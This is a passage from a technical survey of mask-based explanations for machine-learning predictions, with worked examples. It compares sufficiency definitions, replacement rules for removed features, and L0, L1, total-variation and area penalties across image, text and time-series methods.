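with input (1, 1, 1) and replacement value 0. The original prediction is 1. Among binary masks, feature 1 is useless, since its term is zero whether it is kept or replaced, and the ideal mask is {2,3}. But the relaxed mask (0.5, 0, 0) also gives a prediction of exactly 1 and has only one non-zero entry. It beats {2,3} at every positive λ. Rounding its 0.5 up or down gives a prediction of 0, so it doesn't lead back to a sufficient mask either. Kolek and colleagues relax the mask in practice and penalise the sum of its entries. They note that the relaxed problem need not be convex and that its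 solution might not be unique.

The replacement rule must also stay fixed, so that each mask has only one discrepancy. The rule can be random, as long as D is the true average over the draws. In practice, Kolek and colleagues estimate that average from a sample, and sampling error can change which mask minimises the objective. In the four-feature example at λ = 0.001, the objective is 0.003 for {1,2,3} and 0.0045 for {1,2}, so an error of just over 0.0015 in an estimated discrepancy could reverse their order.

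A worse problem arises if the optimiser can also choose the replacement values, because it can then pick values r for which f(r) equals the original prediction, making the empty mask sufficient. Training the model together with a network that selects the features also breaks the condition that only the mask changes during the search, because f changes too.

The theorem describes global minima, but a search can stop before reaching one. In the four-feature example at λ = 0.001, consider a search that changes one feature at a time whenever that lowers the cost. Starting from the empty mask, it adds feature 3, which lowers the cost from 0.9025 to 0.811. Adding feature 1 or feature 2 next would leave the prediction unchanged and raise the cost by 0.001, so the search stops at {3}, although the global minimum has a cost of 0.003. Starting from the full mask, the same search drops feature 4 and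 stops at {1,2,3}, the right answer.

Gradient descent has the same difficulty with features that matter only together. In the product z1·z2 of two mask entries, the slope with respect to each entry is proportional to the other, so if both are zero, gradient descent changes neither. *A Compositional Kernel Model for Feature Learning* (Ruan, Liu and Jordan, 2025) proves a version of this for a flexible regression method that learns a weight for every feature. If a feature helps only in combination with others whose weights are zero, the slope for its own weight can vanish. Once those weights are well away from zero, the slope no longer vanishes and the feature can be recovered.

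### More than one ideal mask

Even when all the conditions hold, the theorem may identify more than one mask. The simplest case is f = z1 OR z2, which outputs 1 if either feature is 1. For the input (1, 1) and replacement value 0, the masks {1} and {2} are both ideal. Both give an objective value of λ, and both are minimisers for every positive λ below 1. Because their objective values are equal, the mask the algorithm returns depends on its starting point or on how it breaks ties.

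The number of ideal masks can be very large. Suppose a model has 20 binary features and outputs 1 if at least 10 of them are 1. If all 20 are 1 and the replacement is 0, any 10 features form an ideal mask, so there are 184,756 ideal masks. Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024) prove in *Local vs. Global Interpretability* that with n binary features, the number of smallest sufficient sets for one input can grow in proportion to 2ⁿ/√n. They use the stricter kind of sufficiency, in which the prediction must stay the same whatever values the other features take. Each set of 10 features in the example is also sufficient in this stricter sense.

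Some features may still belong to every sufficient set. Under the stricter definition, Bassan and colleagues prove that a feature does so exactly when changing it alone can change the prediction. No feature in the OR example meets this condition, because either of the two is enough to keep the prediction the same. Someone who tested the features one at a time would conclude that neither matters, although the prediction depends on the pair.

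### The smallest sufficient set for a whole data distribution

Statisticians ask a similar question about data instead of a single prediction. Given features X and a target Y, which features contain all the information in X about Y? Two common versions of the question require the kept features to preserve either the average of Y given X or the whole distribution of Y given X.

*Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* connects this to masks. Suppose that the model outputs the true average of Y given X, and that removed features are drawn at random from their distribution given the kept ones. The average prediction on the masked input is then the average of Y given the kept values, so a mask is sufficient for a particular input if this average matches the one given all the input's values. The data-distribution version requires the same set of features to be sufficient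 for every input.

This stronger requirement often makes the answer unique. In the OR example, each feature decides the output when the other is 0, so the only set sufficient for all inputs is {1,2}. Bassan and colleagues prove that a non-trivial function always has exactly one subset-minimal set that is sufficient for all inputs. If two sets are each sufficient for all inputs, their intersection is too. Two different subset-minimal sets therefore cannot exist, because their intersection would be sufficient and smaller than either. This argument fails when the set only has to be sufficient for a single input. For (1, 1), {1} and {2} are both sufficient, but their intersection is empty, and the empty mask is insufficient.

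Their proof assumes that every combination of feature values is possible, which may not be true of real data. For example, a table might record a temperature in both Celsius and Fahrenheit, so that either column can replace the other. Ruan and colleagues define the minimal sufficient feature set as the features common to all sufficient sets, if those features are themselves sufficient. If either temperature column alone is enough to predict Y, the two single-column sets share no features, so in general no minimal sufficient set exists. Defining it instead as a sufficient set with the fewest features would ensure that one exists, but in this example there would be two.

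Ruan and colleagues prove that their set exists if X has a positive probability density everywhere, so no combination of feature values is ruled out, or if X is uniformly distributed on a hypercube. They also prove a counterpart of the identification theorem for their regression method. With a small enough positive penalty, every global minimiser gives non-zero weight to exactly the features in the minimal sufficient set. The proof requires the relevant features to be independent of the irrelevant ones, the irrelevant ones to vary, and X to have some power to predict Y. Their penalty applies to the complexity of the fitted function rather than the number of features, but too large a penalty can still remove features that matter, as in the mask theorem.

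When the aim is to preserve the whole distribution of Y, the set of features to keep is usually called the Markov boundary. Given these features, Y is independent of the others, and no proper subset has this property. *Decoupled Causal Discovery* (2026) proves that the Markov boundary is unique under the paper's assumptions. It uses the same overlap argument, showing that the features shared by two Markov boundaries are enough to make Y independent of the rest.

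Wan, Gorantla and colleagues (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly of Markov Boundary for Tabular Prediction*, give conditions under which the Markov boundary is also the unique subset-minimal set that preserves the average of Y:

- A causal graph without cycles describes the data, and the independences in the data are exactly those that the graph implies.
- Every combination of the values that the individual features can take has positive density.
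- Each feature in the boundary affects the average of Y.

The last condition fails for a feature that changes only how widely Y varies. Such a feature is needed to preserve the distribution of Y but not its average, so the ideal mask depends on which of the two it must preserve.

Some kinds of data rule out a unique Markov boundary. *Compositional Covariate Importance Testing via Partial Conjunction of Bivariate Hypotheses* (2025) considers features that always add up to the same total, such as the percentages of ingredients in a mixture, so any one of the p features can be calculated from the other p − 1. If Y depends only on feature 1, then {1} is a Markov boundary, but so is the set of all the other features. The paper treats the second boundary as trivial and looks for conditions that leave a single non-trivial one. Minimising the number of features would also select {1} when p > 2.

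Duplicate information also affects methods that test features one at a time. In *MinShap*, Zheng and Raskutti (2026) define the target as the smallest set of features that predicts as well as the full set. Searching every subset is infeasible, so they keep a feature if removing it alone from the full set makes prediction worse. They note that this matches the smallest set only under standard uniqueness assumptions. With two identical columns, the test would drop both, because each makes the other redundant.

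Even a unique boundary may not be the only useful set when data are limited. Wan and colleagues generated 3,450 artificial prediction tasks with 40 to 1,000 features, trained six kinds of regression model on each, and compared using all the features with using only the true boundary. The median reduction in error from using the boundary ranged from 2% for LASSO, which already selects features, to 35% for ridge regression, which doesn't. Many other sets also did better than using all the features. Leaving out a boundary feature harmed prediction more than adding a redundant one in every comparison they report, so a set slightly too large is usually safer for prediction than one slightly too small.

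## What replaces the features that are removed

Whether a mask is sufficient depends on the values that replace the removed features. Different replacement values can produce a completely different ideal mask, even for the same model and input.

### One loan application, three ideal masks

Suppose a made-up model approves a loan if income + savings − debt is at least 5. One applicant has an income of 6, savings of 4 and a debt of 2. The total is 8, so the model approves the loan. Among all applicants, the three features vary independently:

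- Income is 4 or 6, equally often, with a mean of 5.
- Savings are 0 for three quarters of applicants and 4 for the rest, with a mean of 1.
- Debt is 2 for three quarters of applicants and 6 for the rest, with a mean of 3.

For each mask, the table gives the total when zeros or means replace the other features, and the chance of approval when random draws from the population replace them.

| Features kept | Total with zeros | Total with means | Chance of approval with random draws |
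|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 3 | 19% |
| income | 6 | 4 | 19% |
| savings | 4 | 6 | 75% |
| debt | −2 | 4 | 25% |
| income, savings | 10 | 7 | 75% |
| income, debt | 4 | 5 | 25% |
| savings, debt | 2 | 7 | 100% |
| all | 8 | 8 | 100% |

If the removed features are replaced with zeros, the ideal mask keeps only income. If they are replaced with their means, it keeps only savings, because this applicant's income is close to average and their savings are not. If they are replaced with random draws and the label must never change, it keeps savings and debt, since a drawn debt of 6 could get the application rejected. If a 25% chance of a different label is acceptable, savings alone are enough again.

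Neither fixed rule is neutral. A debt of zero counts in the applicant's favour, and no real applicant has a debt of zero or an income of exactly 5. The model rejects both the all-zero and the all-mean applicant. If the discrepancy depends only on the predicted label, the ideal mask for every rejected applicant is empty under either rule, so it doesn't explain the rejection.

### The options

Replacing removed features with zero takes the least compute, because each mask needs only one run of the model. In an image, zero usually means black, so removing a pixel that is already black changes nothing. Language models often have a special mask token that can be used instead. BERT's original training replaces some words with this token, so it is at least not a new input for the model.

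De Cao and colleagues replace the dropped words with a vector learned during training instead of one chosen by hand. Sharing one vector across many inputs makes it harder for the optimiser to find a replacement that already produces the right prediction. But the vector can still bias predictions toward one label, and inputs with that label then get masks that keep almost no words.

Blurs and moving averages replace a value with a summary of its neighbours. For time series, Crabbé and van der Schaar define three such operators. Let x_t be the value of one feature at time t, and m its mask entry:

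- The moving average gives m·x_t + (1 − m)·μ_t, where μ_t is the average of the feature from W steps before t to W steps after.
- The past-only version averages just the current value and the W values before it, which suits forecasting, where the future is unknown.
- The Gaussian blur averages the whole series, weighting each time t′ by exp(−(t − t′)²/2σ²), with σ = σ_max·(1 − m). An entry of 1 leaves the value alone, and lower entries blur it more widely.

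For a series of length T, computation grows with T² for the full Gaussian blur and with T·W for the moving average. All three replacements remove changes over time but not the overall level. If a patient's heart rate stays at 120 throughout, its moving average is also 120, so a mask cannot show that the model relied on the high rate. Setting μ_t to zero gives zero replacement, which removes the level too.

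Random draws avoid committing to one value. Macdonald and colleagues call their discrepancy for this case the expected distortion. If y is the masked input with its random values filled in, it splits into two terms:

D(m) = ½(f(x) − E[f(y)])² + ½Var[f(y)]

The first term measures how far the average prediction is from the original one, and the second measures how much the prediction varies between draws. For the mask that keeps savings, with approval counted as 1, the average prediction is 0.75. The terms are 0.031 and 0.094, so most of the distortion comes from variation. The second term matters because the first can be zero even when every draw gives a wrong prediction. This happens, for example, if a model outputs 0.5 on the original input but outputs 0 or 1 equally often on the masked ones.

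Computing this average exactly is usually infeasible. One can estimate it by sampling, which requires one model run per draw. Macdonald and colleagues instead pass a mean and a variance through the network layer by layer, treating the values at each layer as Gaussian. This avoids sampling, but it requires the network's weights and introduces an approximation error.

Drawing each feature separately can produce combinations that never occur, such as a wheel in the middle of the sky. Conditional draws avoid this by sampling the removed features from their distribution given the kept ones. Suppose that everyone with savings has a debt of 2, while the overall frequencies stay as above. Keeping savings then fixes the drawn debt at 2, so the total is at least 6 and savings alone are sufficient even with zero tolerance. The ideal mask therefore omits debt, although the model still subtracts it. With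 conditional draws, a feature's value to the mask includes the information it gives about other features, so the mask reflects both the population and the model.

The strictest option requires the same label for every possible filling within some region. It needs no distribution, but the ideal mask depends on the region just as much as it would on a distribution. If the region contains only the values listed above, the ideal mask keeps only savings and debt. If incomes may also fall to zero, no two features guarantee approval, and the ideal mask keeps all three.

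### Baseline, probabilistic and robust sufficiency

Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025), in *Explain Yourself, Briefly!*, sort these options into three kinds of sufficiency. In each case the kept features stay at their values in x, and the question is whether the model's label stays the same:

- Baseline sufficiency requires the same label when the removed features take the values of one fixed vector. Zeros, means, mask tokens and a blur of the input all belong here.
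- Probabilistic sufficiency requires the same label with probability at least 1 − δ when the removed features come from a stated distribution.
- Robust sufficiency requires the same label for every filling that stays within a given distance of x. If the region is the entire input space, this is the abductive explanation described earlier.

Robust sufficiency implies baseline sufficiency if the baseline's masked input is inside the region. It also implies probabilistic sufficiency with δ = 0 if all the draws are inside the region. If only a fraction q of the draws are, the label stays the same with probability at least q.

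The reverse implications need stronger conditions. Under probabilistic sufficiency, the fillings that change the label have a total probability of at most δ, so a baseline filling with a probability above δ must keep the label. In the loan example with independent draws and δ = 0.25, keeping savings is probabilistically sufficient. The filling with an income of 6 and a debt of 2 has probability 0.375, so it must lead to approval. The filling with an income of 4 and a debt of 6 has probability 0.125, which is below δ, and it leads to rejection. With continuous features, any one filling usually has probability zero, so probabilistic sufficiency doesn't guarantee that a particular baseline keeps the label.

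Probabilistic sufficiency with δ = 0 implies robust sufficiency if the region contains finitely many fillings and each has a positive probability. Baseline sufficiency tests only one filling, so in general it implies neither of the others. The difficulty of computing the smallest sufficient set also depends on the kind of sufficiency.

These conditions often fail in practice. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, Bassan and colleagues applied the search method of Carter and colleagues to an ordinary network. Of the pixel subsets it found, 98% passed the robust test and 91% passed with uniform random draws, but only 46% remained sufficient when the other pixels were set to zero. The robust test let each pixel change by at most 0.12, far too little to turn white into black, so the zero baseline was usually outside the range it covered. The test used an adversarial attack, which searches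 for a filling that changes the label but can miss one that exists.

They then trained separate networks, one for each kind, to output their own sufficient subsets. On MNIST, the average subset contained 23.7% of the pixels (about 186) with zeros, 1.4% (about 11) with the robust rule and 0.65% (about 5) with random draws. On film reviews, random replacement instead led to the larger subsets. Networks kept 50% of the words when random words replaced the rest, and 29% when the mask token did. Unlike the mask token, random words can express opinions that push a review towards the opposite label. Each figure comes from a different trained network, so the comparison mixes the effect of the rule with the effect of the training. Even so, the results don't support a general ranking of rules by how large a mask they require.

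### Inputs unlike anything in the training data

The main objection to these replacements is that a half-grey photograph or a review full of mask tokens resembles nothing the model learned from. In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) reject a common version of this objection, which is that nobody can tell whether the prediction changed because information disappeared or because the input looked strange. They argue that, for a single trained model, replacing the features changed the prediction, and there is no further ambiguity.

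Their own objection is that people take an explanation to show what the model learned from data, but on inputs unlike its training data, a network's output depends heavily on its random starting weights and its designers' choices. They imagine fine-tuning BERT to classify the sentiment of single words. Masking the word leaves only the mask token, which never occurred during fine-tuning, so every explanation depends on an output that the training data did little to determine.

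A search for masks makes this worse because it tries many strange inputs and keeps those that produce the target label. Gupta, Saunshi and colleagues (2022), in *New Definitions and Evaluations for Saliency Methods*, searched for masks supporting labels that the network had rejected. One network gave a bird photograph a probability of at least 99% for "bird" and at most 0.001% for "frog". They then ranked the photograph's pixels and restored them to a grey image in that order. With the ranking they found, the probability of "frog" averaged 71% over the whole process, from no pixels restored to all of them. Every restored pixel came from the bird photograph, but the positions of the grey pixels also affect the network's output.

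Gupta and colleagues test masks for completeness and soundness. Completeness requires a mask for a likely label to recover that label's probability, and soundness requires a mask for an unlikely label to fail to give that label a high probability. On 1,000 images, they compared masks learned with grey as the replacement against masks learned with random training images as the replacement. Masks learned with grey scored 0.64 for worst-case completeness and 0.76 for soundness, while masks learned with random images scored 0.84 on both, where 1 is the best score. The masks learned with random images did better even though the tests used grey as the replacement. Coarse, smooth masks also improved soundness. When the masks could vary at full resolution, soundness fell from 0.84 to 0.58, while completeness rose by only 0.02.

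However, a mask that looks meaningless to people is not necessarily an artefact. *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (2020) reports that networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, made confident predictions with 95% of the image masked and nothing recognisable left. The remaining pixel patterns were real regularities of the benchmark and were enough on their own for high test accuracy, even though people would not have wanted the networks to learn them. Telling an artefact from a learned regularity requires a test on new data, since the mask looks equally odd in both cases.

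### How large the effect is

Hase and colleagues compared replacement rules on two tasks, judging the sentiment of film reviews and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They trained ten copies each of BERT and a related model, RoBERTa, with different random seeds, and then removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the words at random. Every rule replaced the same words, so differences in accuracy came from the rule. The best two rules were using the mask token and blocking the model's attention to the removed words. With BERT on film reviews, zero vectors were up to 10.5 points worse than the mask token.

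Replacing the removed words with plausible ones from a language model, and averaging the predictions, regularly scored more than 10 points below the best replacement rule. One possible reason is that the inserted words add evidence of their own, which can lower accuracy even when the input looks realistic.

Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, measured whether masking pushes predictions towards particular classes. They compared how often an image model, the language model Llama-3.1-8B and a tree-based model predicted each class on full and masked inputs from eight medical datasets. On brain scans, black patches shifted predictions towards "healthy" even when the tumour remained visible. When the mask hides the tumour, "healthy" is a reasonable prediction, but the measure still counts it towards the shift. The researchers therefore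 also tested masks that left the central patches visible, since tumours are most likely there, and the shift persisted.

The replacement rule can also change which method looks best. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations*, removed the 10% of each recording that a method ranked highest and measured how well the classifier then performed. A larger fall counted in the method's favour. For Crabbé and van der Schaar's masks on brain recordings of epilepsy, replacing the removed points with means lowered the score to 0.82, and replacing them with zeros lowered it to 0.36. Removing random points left it at 0.94 under both rules. Of the three learned methods compared, Crabbé and van der Schaar's came first with means but not with zeros. On a dataset of physical activities, the two rules gave their masks nearly identical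 scores.

Better masks would not remove the problem, because even a correct mask can shift a model's internal representations. *NICE* (2026) found a clear shift in graph neural networks, which pass messages between connected nodes, when the known correct explanations were used as masks. The paper attributes the shift to the masking itself, which shrinks the messages as they travel through the network.

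### Making masked inputs more familiar

Conditional sampling is the most direct answer, but it requires a second model to generate the missing features, and that model can hide which features the classifier needs. Kolek, Nguyen and colleagues (2021), in *Cartoon Explanations of Image Classifiers*, avoid such a generator for this reason. If the generator always adds a car next to a traffic light, the mask can leave out the car, and a reader can't tell whether the classifier needed it.

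A related risk is that the generator Zheng and colleagues train for time series will restore the removed parts, since it receives the full original series along with the mask. A penalty discourages this by keeping the output close to a version of the series with background noise in those parts. *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability* uses a compromise that needs much less computation: noise with the same mean and standard deviation as the image. This matches the image's overall brightness and contrast, but not its structure.

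Another approach is to train the model on masked inputs so that they are no longer unfamiliar. Hase and colleagues added a randomly masked copy of every example to each training batch. Accuracy on masked inputs rose by up to 22.9 points, and the differences between replacement rules almost vanished. Accuracy on unmasked inputs fell by an average of 0.7 points across six datasets.

Training on masked inputs also changed how sufficient the masks appeared. For the sentence-pair task, Hase and colleagues sampled random masks and kept the best for each input, averaging over several mask sizes. Confidence in the prediction was 1.5 points higher on the masked input than on the full one with ordinary models, but 15.4 points lower with models trained on masked inputs. They conclude that unfamiliar inputs make it easier to find a subset that drives confidence to an extreme. But the sufficiency scores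 changed little on the other datasets in the comparison.

Bassan and colleagues also used masked inputs to train networks that explain themselves. Each training step needed two passes through the network, roughly doubling the computation. With robust masking, accuracy fell by 2.0 points on CIFAR-10 and 4.7 on ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs, but rose slightly on MNIST. Random replacement during such joint training can also limit leakage. But retraining produces a different model, so it cannot be used to explain a black box already in use. Retraining is also impossible for someone who can only query a model through an interface.

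Sridhar and colleagues keep the model frozen and learn a linear correction to its output scores from pairs of full and masked inputs. The correction needs only six parameters for two classes, and it often reduced the shift between classes more than retraining did. Built-in support for missing values was less reliable and made the shift worse for the tree-based model on two datasets. However, the mask then explains the corrected model rather than the original, and a linear adjustment of the scores cannot fix every odd response inside the network.

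CartoonX, a method by Kolek and colleagues, masks an image's wavelet coefficients instead of its pixels. These coefficients describe patterns at different positions and scales. The method converts the masked coefficients back into pixels before running the classifier. Dropping fine-scale coefficients can smooth a region without cutting a hard-edged hole in it, and any sharp detail that remains in the simplified image mattered to the prediction. In one example, a network labelled a photograph of a man holding a dog as "diaper". In the simplified image, the man appears to be holding a baby, which suggests why the network made the mistake.

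CartoonX replaces the dropped coefficients with Gaussian noise that matches the mean and spread of the image's coefficients at each scale. Kolek and colleagues accept that this doesn't reproduce the distribution of real images, so the inputs may be unrealistic. In their visual comparison, the noise gave more meaningful explanations than zeros did, but sampling it makes the search slow. With 16 noise samples per step and 2,000 steps, one explanation took 45 seconds, compared with 34 for masking pixels and 0.5 for Integrated Gradients, a scoring method. Some of the simplified images remained uninterpretable, and the researchers could not tell whether the method had failed or the network had relied on something people cannot recognise.

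## Why count features: the L0 penalty compared with L1 and area penalties

The L0 and L1 penalties are identical on binary masks. A mask that keeps three features has a penalty of 3λ under either. They differ only when entries can lie between 0 and 1, as in most methods that use gradient descent. Moving an entry from 0.6 to 0.5 lowers its L1 penalty from 0.6λ to 0.5λ but leaves its L0 penalty at λ, so the L0 penalty has zero gradient there and gradient descent can't reduce it. Random gates avoid this problem because the average count varies smoothly. Covert and colleagues describe Fong and Vedaldi's method as replacing a binary mask and an L0 penalty with a continuous mask and an L1 penalty. This replacement changes which masks are optimal.

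### Shrinkage

In the four-feature example, f(z) = 0.9·z1·z2 + 0.05·z3, all four inputs are 1 and the replacement value is 0. With λ = 0.3, the L1 objective for a relaxed mask is

(0.95 − 0.9·m1·m2 − 0.05·m3)² + 0.3·(m1 + m2 + m3 + m4)

With the L1 penalty, the minimiser sets m1 and m2 to about 0.925 each and the other two entries to zero, and the output falls to about 0.77. With L0 at the same λ, the minimiser keeps m1 and m2 at 1, and the output is 0.90. Lowering the two entries from 1 to 0.925 raises the discrepancy by 0.030 but reduces the L1 penalty by 0.045, whereas it would not reduce the L0 penalty at all. *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through L0 Regularization* (Louizos, Welling and Kingma, 2017) describes the same contrast for the weights of a neural network, where L1 produces zeros by shrinking values and L0 does not shrink them.

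A smaller λ reduces the shrinkage. In this example, features 1 and 2 have mask entries of 1 once λ is 0.09 or less. But feature 3 has a nonzero entry only when λ is below 0.005, where the entry is 1 − 200λ. At λ = 0.001 that entry is 0.8 and the output is 0.94, whereas L0 returns the ideal mask {1,2,3} and an output of 0.95.

The same thing happens with any smooth model and squared error. When the masked prediction matches the original exactly, the squared error is at its minimum, where its slope is zero. Shrinking a kept entry slightly then adds almost nothing to the discrepancy but still reduces the penalty. So no positive λ makes an exactly sufficient mask the L1 minimiser unless that mask is empty, and the theorem about binary masks has no counterpart for the L1 penalty.

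### Small entries that still pass a feature's value

Shrinkage can go much further when the output doesn't depend on the size of a feature. Suppose f outputs 1 if z1 is positive and 0 otherwise, with x1 = 1 and a replacement value of 0. Any positive entry m1 preserves the label, but m1 = 0 changes it. The L1 penalty is 0.01λ at m1 = 0.01 and 0.001λ at m1 = 0.001, and it keeps falling as m1 approaches zero, so the L1 objective has no minimiser. The L0 penalty is λ for every positive m1, so shrinking the entry doesn't reduce it.

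An entry of 0.001 looks blank on a heat map. A reader would conclude that the model doesn't need the feature, even though the label depends only on that feature.

A relaxed mask with entry m turns a feature's value x into r + m·(x − r), where r is the replacement value. If r is fixed, subtracting r and dividing by m recovers x exactly, however small m is. A network can do something similar with a large weight, such as 1,000 for an entry of 0.001. If r is drawn at random, an input that is 1% original value and 99% noise reveals little about the original, so the size of m better indicates how much information gets through.

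Penalties between L1 and L0 add λ·mᵖ to the loss for each mask entry m, with p between 0 and 1. An entry of 0.01 adds 0.1λ at p = 0.5 and about 0.63λ at p = 0.1. As p approaches zero, the penalty approaches λ for every non-zero entry, as Louizos and colleagues show in a plot.

Relaxed masks still have problems under an L0 penalty. In the example above, all positive values of m1 tie, so nothing pushes m1 to 1. The penalty also allows masks like the earlier one, in which a single entry of 0.5 created an input value that the model happened to respond to. Ruling out such masks requires every entry to be 0 or 1.

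### Rounding a relaxed mask

The usual remedy is to choose a threshold, set the entries above it to 1 and set the rest to 0. This fixes the first example, where 0.925 rounds up to 1 and the output rises to 0.90. But rounding can also make a sufficient mask insufficient. Suppose each of four inputs is 1, the replacement value is 0, and the model outputs 1 if its inputs add up to at least 1 and 0 otherwise. A mask that keeps one feature whole is sufficient, and so is one with four entries of 0.25. The L1 penalty is λ for both masks, while the L0 penalty is λ for the first and 4λ for the second. Rounding the second mask with a threshold of 0.5 removes every feature and changes the output to 0, while a threshold of 0.2 keeps all four features, three more than necessary. The discrepancy therefore needs checking again after rounding.

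Fong and Vedaldi tested their deletion masks by blurring them further, thresholding them at 20 values from 0 to 0.95, and using the results to edit 5,000 images. Masks thresholded between 0.2 and 0.6 tended to cover the part of the image that the original mask had picked out.

Intermediate values may be less common in practice than these examples suggest. Phang, Park and Geras (2020), in *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Map Methods for Model Interpretability*, trained networks to produce masks for photographs with an L1 penalty, and most of these networks produced masks with most values close to 0 or 1. They applied the penalty for keeping pixels only when the classifier labelled the masked image correctly, which gives the prediction priority over size. Forcing the masks to be binary did not greatly improve how well they located objects. In one comparison with a fixed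 classifier, the localisation error was 39.4% with relaxed masks and 42.9% with binary ones. These scores compare the masks with boxes that people drew around objects, so they don't show which masks were smaller or closer to sufficient for the prediction.

*SSplain* compares L0 and L1 more directly by running the same method with a limit on each. At each iteration, gradient descent adjusts the mask, a projection moves a copy of it to the nearest mask within the limit, and a further term pulls the mask and the copy together. For L0, the projection keeps the largest entries and sets the rest to zero. On 100 images of blood vessels in infants' eyes, the L0 version matched or beat the L1 version on every measure, and both did better than nine other explanation methods. The L0 limit was generous, at half of the non-black pixels, and *SSplain* reset the L1 limit at each iteration to match it. The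 difference between L0 and an ordinary L1 penalty could be larger.

A different approach adds a term that discourages intermediate values. One candidate is the mask entropy that Crabbé and van der Schaar use to measure how easy a mask is to read:

−Σ [m·ln(m) + (1 − m)·ln(1 − m)]

An entropy penalty, summed over the mask's entries, is zero for a binary mask and highest when every entry is 0.5. For example, a mask with three entries of 0.9 and seven of 0 has an entropy of 0.98 nats, while a mask with ten entries of 0.5 has an entropy of 6.93 nats. A mask that keeps every feature also has zero entropy, so an entropy penalty could supplement a size penalty but not replace it.

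*Learning Quantifiable Visual Explanations Without Ground-Truth* rejects L1 because it often gives masks that are less sharp and harder to interpret. Instead, it applies a softmax across the whole mask and penalizes the entropy of the resulting probability distribution over positions. If the softmax is sharp, a binary mask that keeps k positions has a penalty of about ln(k), so smaller masks usually have a lower penalty. But an all-zero mask and an all-one mask have the same penalty, because both give a uniform distribution. With a threshold of 0.5, the method's masks covered 20.5% of the image on a digit dataset, compared with 41.8% for Grad-CAM, a popular scoring method. On bird photographs the two were almost equal, at 26.5% and 26.4%. The experiments compared the method with other explanation methods, not with the same masks trained with L1, so they don't test the stated objection to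 L1.

### L1 with total variation

Neither L0 nor L1 takes account of where the kept pixels are. Four adjacent pixels cost the same as four scattered ones, and scattered pixels can form the fine patterns that disrupt an image classifier. Phang and colleagues therefore add total variation, which measures how much the mask changes between neighbouring pixels:

λ·Σ m(i,j) + β·Σ [(m(i,j) − m(i,j+1))² + (m(i,j) − m(i+1,j))²]

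On a binary mask, the second sum is the number of edges between kept and replaced pixels. For four kept pixels away from the image border, it is 8 if they form a two-by-two block and 16 if they are isolated from each other.

Total variation penalizes thin structures, such as blood vessels, more than compact ones of the same area. A ten-by-ten square has 40 edges, whereas a line one pixel wide and 100 pixels long has 202. Squaring the differences also penalizes soft boundaries less than sharp ones. A single step from 0 to 1 adds 1 to the penalty, but ten steps of 0.1 add only 0.1 in total. *SSplain* uses absolute differences, so both add 1. It also gives the term a very small weight and confines the mask to vessel pixels.

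### Area penalties and extremal masks

*Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* objects to adding these terms together at all. The model's score, the mask's area and its smoothness have no common unit, so different weights give different masks with no clear way of comparing them. The paper's alternative is to fix the area. If a is the share of the n pixels to keep, the penalty is

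R_a(m) = ‖vecsort(m) − r_a‖²

Here vecsort(m) lists the entries of the mask in ascending order, and r_a is a list of (1 − a)·n zeros followed by a·n ones. With four entries and a = 0.5, the mask (0.9, 0.1, 0.6, 0) becomes (0, 0.1, 0.6, 0.9), and its squared distance from r_a = (0, 0, 1, 1) is 0.18. A mask with four entries of 0.5 has a penalty of 1, although its entries sum to 2, as those of r_a do. Only a binary mask that keeps exactly two features has a penalty of zero, so the term both controls the mask's size and discourages intermediate values.

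The penalty's weight starts at 300 and doubles twice during the optimisation, so that the area constraint holds almost exactly and the weight no longer sets a trade-off.

The method enforces smoothness separately, by building each mask from a coarser one. The paper's blur takes the largest weighted value in the neighbourhood, so a 1 stays a 1 and the values around it decrease gradually, whereas an ordinary blur would reduce an isolated 1 to a fraction.

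The extremal mask is the smallest-area mask that reaches a required score. If the search at each area is exact, finding this mask also shows that every smaller smooth mask falls short. In practice, gradient descent can miss the best mask of a given area, and a smaller but less smooth mask might also reach the score.

The sweep is easiest to interpret if the score rises with area. Below the smallest sufficient area, it did so for 98.45% of the ImageNet validation images. Some of these images met the condition automatically, because an image whose smallest sufficient area was 5% or 10% had at most one smaller area to test. The comparison with the older L1 masks was visual.

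### Dynamask: area penalties for time series

Crabbé and van der Schaar use the same area penalty in Dynamask, their method for time series, along with an optional penalty on jumps between consecutive time steps. They tested Dynamask in three experiments, each with less certain ground truth than the one before.

The first experiment used a simple formula instead of a trained network. Each series had 50 features and 50 time steps, and the output was a sum of squares over a known set of inputs. In one version only a few features mattered, and in the other only a few time steps did. Over ten repetitions, Dynamask and four scoring methods all had a precision of 0.99 or 1.00, so nearly every input they selected was relevant. Dynamask's recall, the share of relevant inputs it found, was 0.58 with few relevant features and 0.68 with few relevant time steps. The other methods had a recall between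 0.14 and 0.16.

These figures are areas under curves that cover a range of thresholds, so a method can rank the inputs perfectly and still have low recall if most of its scores are small. The near-perfect precision of the other methods suggests that this happened here, and that Dynamask's recall is higher partly because its scores are nearly binary.

In the second experiment, the data switched between two hidden states. There were three features and 200 time steps, and the label at each step depended on feature 2 in one state and on feature 3 in the other. The researchers trained a recurrent network on 800 such series and looked for extremal masks on the rest. The results for the two best methods, averaged over five repetitions, were:

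| Measure | Dynamask | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Precision (area under curve) | 0.88 | 0.56 |
| Recall (area under curve) | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| Inputs marked as important | 32% | 87% |
| Area under precision-recall curve | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Area under ROC curve | 0.93 | 0.91 |

One third of the inputs determined the labels, so Dynamask's selection was almost exactly the right size. The methods differ much less in the last two rows, which depend only on how each method ranks the inputs, so Dynamask's main advantage was in choosing how many inputs to select. However, the researchers defined the correct third by how they generated the labels, not by what the network used. The other features also carried information about the hidden state, which the network needed to infer.

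The third experiment used hospital records from the MIMIC-III dataset. A recurrent network predicted whether intensive-care patients would die, from 31 features over 48 hours. The researchers took the observations that each method ranked highest and replaced each one with its feature's average over time. Replacing Dynamask's choices changed the predictions most but rarely flipped the predicted outcome. Like the deletion game, this experiment doesn't test sufficiency.

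### A hard budget solved by Frank-Wolfe

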